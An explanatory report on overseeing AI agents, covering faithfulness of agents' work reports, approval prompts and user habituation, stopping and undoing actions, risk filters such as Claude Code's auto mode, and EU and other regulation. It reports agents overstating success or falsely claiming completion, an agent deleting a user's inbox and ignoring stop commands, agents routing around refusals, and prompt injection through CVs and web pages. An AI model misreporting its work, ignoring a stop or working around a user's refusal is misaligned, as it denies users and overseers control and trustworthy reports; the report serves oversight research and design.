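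A report that the model writes is much less dependable than a log. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of those sessions and found that 37 percent contained at least one claim that was false or that the records did not support. In a separate set of 339 such claims, which users had challenged and agents had then admitted or corrected, 69 percent overstated the success of the work. One agent said its change would ensure that certain database tables existed, but when the user restarted the server, the same errors appeared because the new code discarded every command it should have run.

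An agent may also report work as finished when it has only passed it on. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), which tested nine deployed systems, found a 6.2 percent rate of false completion reports under ordinary conditions. The rate rose to 64.4 percent when the experimenters removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. Similarly, a booking agent that left the hotel to a partner's agent might tell the user that the whole trip was booked.

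With a complete log, software can check such reports automatically. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the record of the work. It scored 93 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising sound and unsound reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when it was simply given the record and asked to find unfaithful claims. A provider could run this kind of check before the user sees the report, though the detector is itself a model and will sometimes be wrong.

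### How much to show

Few people will read a complete log of a booking that took dozens of steps, but a short report may leave out what they need. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured how much such reports omit. They wrote 4,799 questions about what had happened in 37 coding tasks, such as what had failed and which risks remained. A language model then tried to answer the questions from different records of the same work.

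| What the model read | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports to its user | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal window | 73.6% |
| The full record | 92.7% |

The text from the terminal window averaged about 25,500 characters, compared with 6,600 for the reports. A person would probably do worse than the model with the longer records, since people get tired and skip parts. When asked directly, the agents answered 93.6 percent of the questions, but a user has to know that something happened before they can ask about it.

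Length was only part of the problem. Xu and colleagues found that the largest share of the missing information was detail about events that the reports did mention. Adding specific evidence raised the score by about 19 percentage points, while adding a bare mention of an event made no measurable difference. For example, the booking agent could replace the bare mention "there was a problem with the payment" with "the first payment timed out, so the airline may have charged you 220 euros twice", so that the user knows what to look for on their bank statement.

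Choosing a report's contents better also helps when the report cannot be longer. When Xu and colleagues had a model that could see the full record rewrite reports at the same total length, the score rose by about eight points. Most of the gap remained, so a summary works best when the user can reach the details behind it. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies also wanted this, and they particularly valued the list of assumptions. A booking agent could show the dates, total price and cancellation terms, taken from the airline's and hotel's own records. Below these it could list its assumptions, such as that the user wanted to arrive the day before and needed no checked luggage, and link each item to the email or page behind it.

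A regulator could fairly easily require a complete log of an agent's actions, because an inspector can compare the log with what the scaffold did. A rule for the summary, which most users will read instead, would be harder to write. A list of every assumption the agent made would be pages long, and the order of importance varies by user. When an agent books a trip, for example, whether its assumption about luggage belongs near the top depends on who is travelling.

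## Asking the user first, and letting the user stop or undo

A log showing that the agent chose a ticket for the wrong month is most useful while the user can still prevent or fix the mistake. The user might refuse the purchase before the agent makes it, correct the agent while watching it work, stop it partway through, or reverse the purchase afterwards.

For approval, the scaffold has to pause between the model's request and its effect. It shows the user a prompt, such as "Pay 580 euros to this airline?", and pays only if the user accepts. For supervision, it has to show the work at a pace a person can follow. For interruption, it has to stop without leaving a step half finished or starting a new one. Reversal requires a record of how things stood before the agent acted and some way to restore them. Dhanorkar found that developers also exercise control before the agent acts, by restricting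 it and working out a plan with it.

### Stopping an agent partway

A safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, takes the incident as a sign that instructions in ordinary language may not be enforced limits. A stop button has the same weakness if it only sends the model another message. It is more dependable if it makes the scaffold refuse every further tool request, whatever the model produces.

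Feng and colleagues ask whether an agent that is told to stop should abort at once or finish the step under way, and how it should roll back recent work. If the user presses stop just after the scaffold has sent a payment to an airline, cutting the connection would not cancel the payment and might lose the booking reference. The scaffold should therefore wait for the airline's response and then start nothing new. If it is deleting 5,000 emails, it should abort immediately. Designers can make this choice easier by keeping steps small.

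*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that when a user refuses an action, agents look for another way to complete the task. If a user rejects a flight on 11 April because the month is wrong but does not say so, the agent may book a train for the same day.

### What a user can undo

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents choose reversible actions when they can. They can write drafts instead of sending messages, move files to a recycle bin instead of erasing them, and do a dry run, which shows what a command would change without making the change. A coding agent's changes are easier to reverse because programmers usually keep their work under version control, which stores earlier versions of each file. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode that lets it edit files within a project without asking first, since the user can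 review those edits later.

A record of the prior state cannot undo a message that someone has already read. If the booking agent copies a private email into a hotel's booking form, the hotel can delete its copy, but the user cannot tell whether anyone kept another. A user can replace a leaked password, but not a leaked date of birth. A user can sometimes recover a payment, but only if the airline or the card issuer refunds it, perhaps less a fee, or if the law on mistaken contracts entitles the user to the money.

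An agent can give its user time to undo some actions that would otherwise be irreversible. A mail program can hold each message for 30 seconds before sending it, and a booking agent can reserve a cancellable room while its user is asleep. However, cancellable rooms and flexible fares are often more expensive.

*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. People could then focus on the actions they cannot undo. At present, many prompts do not make clear what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but accepting it lets the agent run any code the file contains.

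### Why approval prompts wear out

Heckman and Wobbrock wanted users to have a say over which computers their agents entered, but warned in 1999 that asking permission each time was impractical for an agent that moved quickly between servers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that, in earlier studies of security warnings, showing people a permission request did not ensure that they understood it, and people paid less attention to a warning the more often they saw it.

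People who use coding agents approve nearly every permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97 percent. These rates alone don't show that users are careless, because a careful user would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless. A more informative figure is that the same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposed, though people may also reject a plan simply because they have thought of a better one.

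Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. The drop may also partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click without reading get through more of them. Anthropic published the results to support a change to its product, but the overall refusal rate is so low that even a large error in it would still mean most testers missed the dangerous command.

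Reviewing habits also change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. They approved 27.9 percent of these submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth. Meanwhile, their comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient toward all code.

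Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than well-founded trust, because comments fell most among reviewers whose approvals rose most. But a reviewer who rightly trusts an agent more would also find less to comment on, and the agents received updates during those months. The study did not measure the code's quality, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

Many users eventually turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. In 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files, the user had turned on automatic approval for all actions. Some users may therefore never see the prompts that a designer adds for safety.

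Experienced users still pay some attention to agents whose actions they approve automatically. Anthropic studied how users' habits change with experience in a February report, available as The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted Claude Code in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This suits programming, where version control can undo most edits. With a booking agent, the user could easily interrupt only after the payment has been made.

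### Watching an agent work

Experiments suggest that supervising an agent helps people avoid manipulative website designs. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on websites with designs such as boxes already ticked in the seller's favour. Participants could watch the agent, override it and let it resume. In 14 of 16 tasks, they were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising. Often this was because they ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. A user who stopped a booking agent this way would avoid the manipulation, but the agent would not have made the booking.

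The participants also noticed less manipulation when supervising the agent. When asked, they reported seeing none 66 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent when working alone. They tended to look only at what the agent had selected. One said of the products it had passed over, "I did not even see other ones." Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and the live browser, and often missed actions because the screen changed so fast.

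Heckman and Wobbrock advised slowing the agent down, which would help when the screen changes too fast, but supervision can also fail because it takes too long. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, note that long tasks often run for 10 to 30 minutes, and few people will watch a browser closely for half an hour. One participant would rather do the job themselves than check every step. It seems better to let the agent search for flights at full speed and slow it down only when it is about to commit the user to something.

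People may have more influence before the agent starts. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising agents on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not help people as much in correcting such actions once they were visible. A user who reads "fly on 11 April" in a plan can correct the month in a few seconds. If the agent looks up the date only after the user has approved the plan, the user can't catch the error this way.

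### How often to ask

Zhou and colleagues treat deciding when an agent should check with the user as a problem of saving time. If the agent asks after every step, the user spends the whole task answering, but if it asks only at the end, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

As a simplified example, suppose a booking takes 30 steps of ten seconds each, the agent goes wrong at one step in 50, and each check takes the user ten seconds. Checking after every step adds about 300 seconds. With one check at the end, the agent makes 0.6 mistakes on average and each wastes about half the task, so the check and the repeated work add about 100 seconds. Checking every ten steps adds about 60 seconds, half for the checks and half for repeated work. In general, if a check takes c seconds and a step takes s seconds and goes wrong with probability p, the best interval between checks is about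 √(2c/(ps)) steps, which is ten in this example.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, 39 of 48 participants preferred checks during the task to a single check at the end, and they finished 13.5 percent sooner with those checks. But the simplified calculation assumes that a check finds every mistake and that the agent can redo any step. The agent cannot redo the purchase of a non-refundable ticket, so the user needs to check just before that step, even if no check is scheduled then.

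Heckman and Wobbrock offered another way to decide what an agent should ask the user about. They borrowed a distinction from philosopher Jim Moor between clear standards, which a machine can apply from facts alone, and fuzzy ones, which also require justification. An agent could cut the power when a vehicle exceeds 120 kilometres an hour, but it should not buy a fabric "if it will look attractive". Language models now produce plausible answers to fuzzy questions, so the distinction is less useful as a limit on what agents can do, but it still identifies choices that users may want to make themselves. Tang and colleagues' participants were happy to let the agent fill in forms, but wanted to choose between products themselves.

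### What a filter can add

A designer can also reduce the number of prompts by using software to select which actions need one. This could greatly increase the share of harmful actions the user stops. Suppose a user reads one prompt in ten and, when reading, spots 80 percent of harmful actions. If the agent asks about every action, the user stops 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 percent, of the harmful ones, which is in line with the catch rate of 5 to 17 percent in Anthropic's experiment. Suppose instead that a filter passes on only a few risky actions, including 90 percent of the harmful ones, and the user reads every prompt. The user then stops 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent, of the harmful actions.

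The 72 percent figure holds only if the filter recognises 90 percent of harmful actions, it raises few enough false alarms for users to keep reading the prompts, and users who read them still spot 80 percent of the harmful actions when prompted only about risky ones.

Anthropic's filter for Claude Code shows how the first two conflict. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders them. Anthropic measured how often each version flagged ordinary actions by its own staff and how often it missed 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 actions are harmful and each flagged action produces a prompt.

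| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions flagged | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| False alarms per 10,000 actions | 849 | 40 |
| Harmful actions stopped if the user reads every prompt | 75% | 66% |
| Harmful actions stopped if the user reads one in ten | 7% | 7% |

The first stage misses less, but few people would read over 800 prompts to find nine harmful actions. If they read one in ten of those prompts and all 48 from the second filter, the second filter protects them far better, even though it misses more. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire and reaches the same conclusion, that passing too many actions to a person can make an agent less safe. It adds that an attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests.

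Yan tested the remaining assumption on people without software backgrounds. Each of 113 participants supervised the same simulated day of email, travel and shopping, in which an assistant proposed 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying a 25-dollar lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action. A second group decided on ten actions that a model had selected, including all seven that went beyond the task. A third group first set rules to allow, ask about or forbid four kinds of action, such as spending money.

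| | Asked about everything | Filter | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overstepping actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The filter caught every action that overstepped, but users still approved 46 percent of those actions when asked. If users stop only 54 percent of the harmful actions they read about, the 72 percent in the calculation falls to 49 percent. The third group did worst largely because its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the overstepping actions that came up.

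Not all the overstepping actions in Yan's study were harmful, so these figures look worse than they are. In every group, more than four in five of the people who were asked let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they may well have been glad of the call. Fewer approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. No real money was at stake, and the study took about 11 minutes, too short to cause much fatigue. The experiment does show that a good filter does not make a prompt effective if the user sees nothing wrong with the request.

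Anthropic has gone further and mostly removed the person from these decisions. In its "auto mode", the filter blocks risky actions, and Claude Code looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In the experiment with the testers, the filter blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

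The filter reads only the user's messages and the actions the agent requests. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which might bias the filter's decision, and the web pages and files, which might contain planted instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter correctly classified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A user who asks a booking agent to "sort out the hotel" may or may not want it to cancel the existing room and lose the deposit, and only the user knows. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

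### Who takes the blame

One reason to leave decisions with users is that they know things the agent may not, such as which month they meant and whether they would get up at four in the morning to save 60 euros. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that, while the agent was working, people often changed their minds about what counted as a correct result. They expect users' review to remain important even as models improve. A user may also catch an error that no designer foresaw. Finally, the money and mail belong to the user, which is a reason to let them decide even if they sometimes decide badly.

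Critics reply that a prompt can make someone responsible without giving them control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a person with limited control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation.

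*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to AI. Its examples include Air France flight 447, whose pilots took most of the blame for the crash because the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognised. According to the paper, a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot's advice and misses a dangerous combination of drugs would be blamed in the same way. A booking agent's user could also be blamed after clicking "allow" on the fifty-first prompt of the evening, because the provider could point to the approval recorded in the log.

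Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that using agents may make people worse at overseeing them. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that the more a system does, the less practised its operator is when it fails. Someone who has not searched for a flight in two years may no longer know that 580 euros is a high price. They want developers to add pauses at important moments, and they want companies to rotate their reviewers and teach them to recognise fatigue. A consumer at home has nobody to rotate with, so the agent's design has to provide most of the protection.

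Both sides could agree that people can catch mistakes when they have enough time, information and power to refuse. They disagree about how often an agent's users have all three, and the experiments favour the critics. Catch rates ranged from about 5 percent, when the action was one more command in a long session, to 60 percent, when actions were plainly described in a short session. Providers also can't rely on users' own impressions, because Yan's participants reported high control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the least.

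A provider that wants credit for asking its users first could test whether they catch mistakes. As Anthropic did, it could show ordinary users a deliberate mistake in a trial, such as a ticket for the wrong month, both early and late in a session. If 80 percent refuse the ticket, the provider has a fair case for leaving that decision to users. If only 5 percent refuse it, a logged approval is very weak evidence of who was at fault for a wrong ticket.

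## How law makes design and testing compulsory

A provider that shows users a deliberately wrong ticket to test whether they notice does so voluntarily. Legislatures usually make such tests or design measures compulsory through a four-step process. First, a statute sets a general requirement, such as "an appropriate level of cybersecurity". Engineers then write a technical standard that specifies how to meet it. Before sale, the provider or an outside body assesses the product. After sale, a public authority monitors the product for failures and can order it off the market.

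For the booking agent, a statute might require effective protection against payments the user never authorised. A standard could specify that the scaffold keeps a running total and finishes one payment before checking the next. An assessor would check the code and the test records, and an authority could order a recall if customers lost money anyway. Because the statute contains no technical detail, it can stay the same when agents change. But the user's protection depends heavily on whoever writes the standard.

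### How security by design became law

"Security by design" means considering security while planning a system instead of adding it to a finished one. A task force of the US Defense Science Board described computer security as a design problem in 1970, and Saltzer and Schroeder published their design principles for secure systems in 1975. For decades this was only advice, and companies had little reason to follow it. Buyers cannot easily tell whether a program is secure, so they won't pay much extra for security, and the maker often doesn't bear the cost of a break-in.

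European law on personal data made the advice a legal duty. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights decided *I v Finland*, a case brought by a nurse with HIV who suspected that colleagues had read her patient file. She could not prove it because the hospital's system recorded only the five most recent consultations of a file, and only by department. The court held that Finland had violated her right to private life. It found that being able to claim compensation afterwards was not enough, because the state owed her practical and effective protection against unauthorised access.

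The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, made design an explicit requirement. Under Article 25, an organisation that decides how to process personal data must build in protection both when it plans the processing and when it carries it out. The regulation encourages companies that only write the software to build in protection too, but does not require it.

The EU's AI Act places design duties on the maker. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree, 2022) described the original proposal for the Act as continuing the "by design" trend that the GDPR began.

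### Which agents count as high-risk

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are broad enough to cover them. But most of the Act's design duties apply only to high-risk systems.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under other EU laws, as many medical devices do. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A system may also be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas,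 including employment, education and law enforcement. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk and, for example, does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but one that profiles people is always high-risk.

A recruiting agent that ranks job applicants and invites the best to an interview is therefore high-risk. The booking agent normally isn't, although it can lose its user thousands of euros. When the Commission adds uses to Annex III, it must consider how autonomously a system acts, whether a person can override it and how easily someone can reverse the result. Those criteria suit agents well, but the Commission can add uses only within the eight areas. None of them covers holiday travel, so the legislature would have to amend the Act to include it.

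General assistants are harder to classify because Muse or a Dot might book flights and also rank job applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms. Under the draft, a disclaimer alone is not enough if the same materials show that such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

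Providers of agents outside the high-risk class still have some duties. The Act forbids harmful manipulation, and since 2 August 2026 its transparency rules have required providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. A hotel clerk who takes a call from an AI booking agent should therefore learn that the caller is a machine.

The law also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and reduce any "systemic" risks, including loss of human control. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this, including by testing models together with the tools and scaffolds that turn them into agents. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, 24 providers had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta, the maker of Muse, had refused.

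### What the Act requires of a high-risk agent

Articles 9 and 13 to 15 set out the main requirements for design and testing. For the recruiting agent, they require roughly the following.

| Article | General requirement | Example for the recruiting agent |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life | Look for ways it could reject good applicants unfairly, and test for them |
| 13 | Give deployers usable instructions | State how accurate it is and for which groups it does worse |
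| 14 | Make effective human oversight possible | Let a recruiter understand, overrule and stop it |
| 15 | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Resist a CV that contains hidden instructions |

Under Article 9, the provider must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then control the remaining risks and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must also test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. A provider of the recruiting agent would therefore have to decide what error rate is acceptable before seeing the results, which makes it harder to justify whatever rate the tests show.

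Article 14 requires that overseers be able to monitor a system, override it and bring it to a halt "in a safe state". The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers ways to check this, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist seems too weak a test for agents. An assessor can use one to confirm that the recruiting agent has a stop button, but not to find out whether a recruiter who has accepted 50 rankings in a row will still notice a bad one. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, most of the testers missed a dangerous command.

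Article 15 lists several kinds of attack that a provider must guard against, including data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. It does not use the term "prompt injection", but a CV that tells the agent to rank the applicant first is an input of this kind. Like the other articles, it contains no figures. The provider must declare how accurate its system is, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy for a recruiting agent.

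### Standards, assessment and supervision

Technical standards are supposed to give words like "appropriate" a definite meaning. The process for a high-risk system runs as follows.

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard, and their joint committee on AI drafts it.
2. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The text is then a harmonised standard. A provider who follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities treat the product as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.
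3. The provider carries out a conformity assessment. For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, it assesses itself. Many medical devices and some biometric systems need an independent assessor, called a notified body.
4. The provider signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, the sign found on toys and kettles. It must also enter most Annex III systems in an EU database.
5. After sale, the provider collects data on how the system performs and reports serious incidents. National authorities, or in some cases the Commission's AI Office, can demand documents, order a recall and impose fines. National authorities can also inspect premises unannounced and, under certain conditions, read the source code.

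Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but a provider that meets the requirements in some other way has to work out for itself what they mean in practice and persuade an authority that its interpretation is correct. Most companies will probably follow the standard because it is easier, which gives it much of the force of a rule.

The Act also covers changes after sale. A provider needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes it planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A provider that has tested three models and documented its plan to switch among them could therefore switch without a new assessment. If it moved the recruiting agent to a fourth, untested model, it would probably have to assess the agent again.

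### The postponement of 2026

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Those for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the standards were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives this as one reason for amending the Act, along with member states' delays in setting up the authorities and assessment systems they needed.

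Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records the Council's final approval on 29 June and the new dates. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the recruiting agent, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

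The Commission had wanted the duties to start only after it confirmed that standards were available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Council and Parliament rejected this in favour of fixed dates. Fixed dates let companies plan and prevent anyone from delaying the law indefinitely by delaying a standard. But if the standards are delayed again, providers will have to ensure "appropriate" accuracy and oversight without an agreed definition of "appropriate".

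The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, until their design changes significantly. This may not matter much for agents, since few providers will leave an agent unchanged for long.

### Whether a product-safety law suits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues' broadest objection is that the Act treats an agent as a fixed product, although its risks depend on the tools, permissions and environment it is given later.

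The Act's accuracy requirement presupposes a correct answer, but an agent that distributes scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency against equity, and there may be no single correct allocation. The robustness requirement fits agents better, but the Act mainly treats robustness as resistance to technical faults, to be achieved through backups and fail-safe plans. These do little about an agent that pursues its goal by means its user never intended. A stop button works best when there is a safe state to return to, which an agent no longer has once it has emailed rejections to 300 applicants.

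Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act scatters responsibility. Several companies shape an agent's behaviour: the one that trained the model, the provider, the deployer and the makers of the tools it calls. The deployer often chooses the agent's accounts and permissions but has light duties. The provider must design oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, but they find no clear duty on the deployer to put those measures into practice. Most third-party toolmakers fall outside the Act's main categories.

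Critics also object to industry's influence over the rules. Companies supply most members of the committee that drafts the standards, and academics and civil society groups often lack the money to take part. The expected accuracy standard describes metrics and methods but sets no minimum score. Providers also judge for themselves whether their systems are high-risk, which is often unclear. In an expert study of 106 uses of AI, nearly 40 percent did not fit conclusively into one of the Act's risk classes.

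The best reply to the first objection is Article 9, which requires providers to manage risk through a "continuous iterative process" throughout a system's life and to analyse data from its actual use. Gardhouse and colleagues call the article a partial corrective, because it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information. That limit is less restrictive than it may seem, because spending caps, narrow permissions, filters and the separation of planning from reading are all matters of design. If monitoring shows that deployers keep giving the recruiting agent access to the company's payroll, the provider can be expected to make that access harder to grant.

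The Act also connects the companies more closely than the second objection implies. Under an amended Article 25, a company that turns a general assistant into a high-risk system becomes its provider. The original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe its oversight measures, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions. Together, these articles arguably oblige the deployer to carry out those measures. But the original provider owes no help under Article 25 if it has clearly specified that others should not adapt its system for high-risk uses, and such a clause could easily become standard in contracts.

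The Commission can limit industry's influence by imposing its own specifications if the standards process fails. A provider that exempts its own Annex III system must document its reasons and register the system, and an authority can overrule it. Much therefore depends on whether the authorities have enough capable staff.

The objection about enforcement seems stronger than the one about the Act's text. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025 for all its work, from promoting research to supervising models, while METR, a nonprofit that concentrates on the risks of agents built on the most advanced models, had 30. They report that the AI Office's base pay for senior technical staff was $52,000 to $109,000, while METR offered research engineers and similar staff $200,000 to $340,000. The amended Act adds to the AI Office's work by making it supervise systems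 whose provider also built the underlying model, as with Muse.

In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg propose moving oversight towards the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates several agents. The leak that Peters-Gill and colleagues produced with three protected agents supports this proposal, because an assessor who examined each agent separately could have approved all three.

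### The Cyber Resilience Act

Panai, Feliciano and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, point out that providers of agents face the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act alongside the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act matters for the booking agent because its coverage does not depend on whether the agent is classed as high-risk. It covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, together with any remote processing that the maker provides and the product needs to work. A booking agent sold as a phone app would normally be covered, but one that exists only as a website might not be.

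The maker has to assess the product's security risks and take account of them from planning through to maintenance. Among other things, the product must:

- have secure settings when the customer first uses it;
- prevent unauthorised access and expose as few points of attack as possible;
- record relevant security events;
- receive security updates, normally for at least five years.

The regulation entered into force in December 2024 and takes effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The design duties apply from 11 December 2027. The regulation uses harmonised standards and the CE mark in the same way as the AI Act. Makers of most ordinary software may assess their own products.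 A high-risk AI system that meets the regulation's security requirements also counts as meeting those in Article 15 of the AI Act.

Under the regulation, makers may only sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". This is difficult for agents because prompt injection is well known and exploitable, but nobody has a complete fix. Read literally, the rule might keep every general-purpose agent that reads web pages off the European market. However, the requirement applies on the basis of the maker's risk assessment, so an authority could accept an agent whose maker had limited what an injection can achieve, for instance by keeping text from outside sources from triggering payments. A harmonised standard could settle the question, and would then influence how companies build agents more than the wording of the regulation does.

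### Voluntary frameworks

Several governments outside the EU have chosen guidance for agents instead of binding rules. In the United States, NIST, which develops standards but cannot enforce them, began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. It supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research into security and identity.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, gives more direct advice to organisations that use agents. They should limit an agent's tools and permissions before using it, and decide at which points a person must approve an action. They should also test the agent, introduce it gradually, monitor it, and tell users what it can do. This advice is similar to Wobbrock's 1998 recommendations on security, testing and attention to users. South Korea, whose general AI law took effect in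 January 2026, also plans a guide on agents.

| Measure | Binding? | Does it cover the booking agent? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes | Normally not | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, transparency duties | Yes | Yes, when it deals with people | August 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | Yes, if sold as an app | September 2026 for reports, December 2027 for design |
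| NIST initiative | No | Identity work begins with agents inside companies | Under way |
| Singapore's framework | No | Yes, for organisations that deploy it | January 2026 |
| South Korea's guide | No | Not yet settled | Planned |

Voluntary guidance can be quick to issue and easy to change. Singapore's framework has been in use for most of 2026, while the EU's high-risk duties will not apply for another year. Companies may also follow voluntary guidance because a large customer insists on it.

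In 2018 the British government published a voluntary code on security by design for makers of internet-connected household devices, and warned that it would legislate if they did not comply quickly. The code did not achieve enough, and by 2021 the government had decided to legislate. Since April 2024 British law has banned easily guessed default passwords on such devices. If device makers would not reliably take such a simple measure voluntarily, developers of software agents are unlikely to accept the loss of usefulness that comes with stronger defences against prompt injection.

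### Assessors inside the companies

Two of the largest AI companies have given outside evaluators access without any law requiring it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

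An assessor inside a company can see failed tests and models that customers never use, whereas a notified body usually examines what the provider submits. But the company chooses its inside assessors and agrees to the terms, and it may choose differently next time. A European inspector who arrives unannounced needs no such agreement but may know much less about what to look for.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law for the leading AI developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

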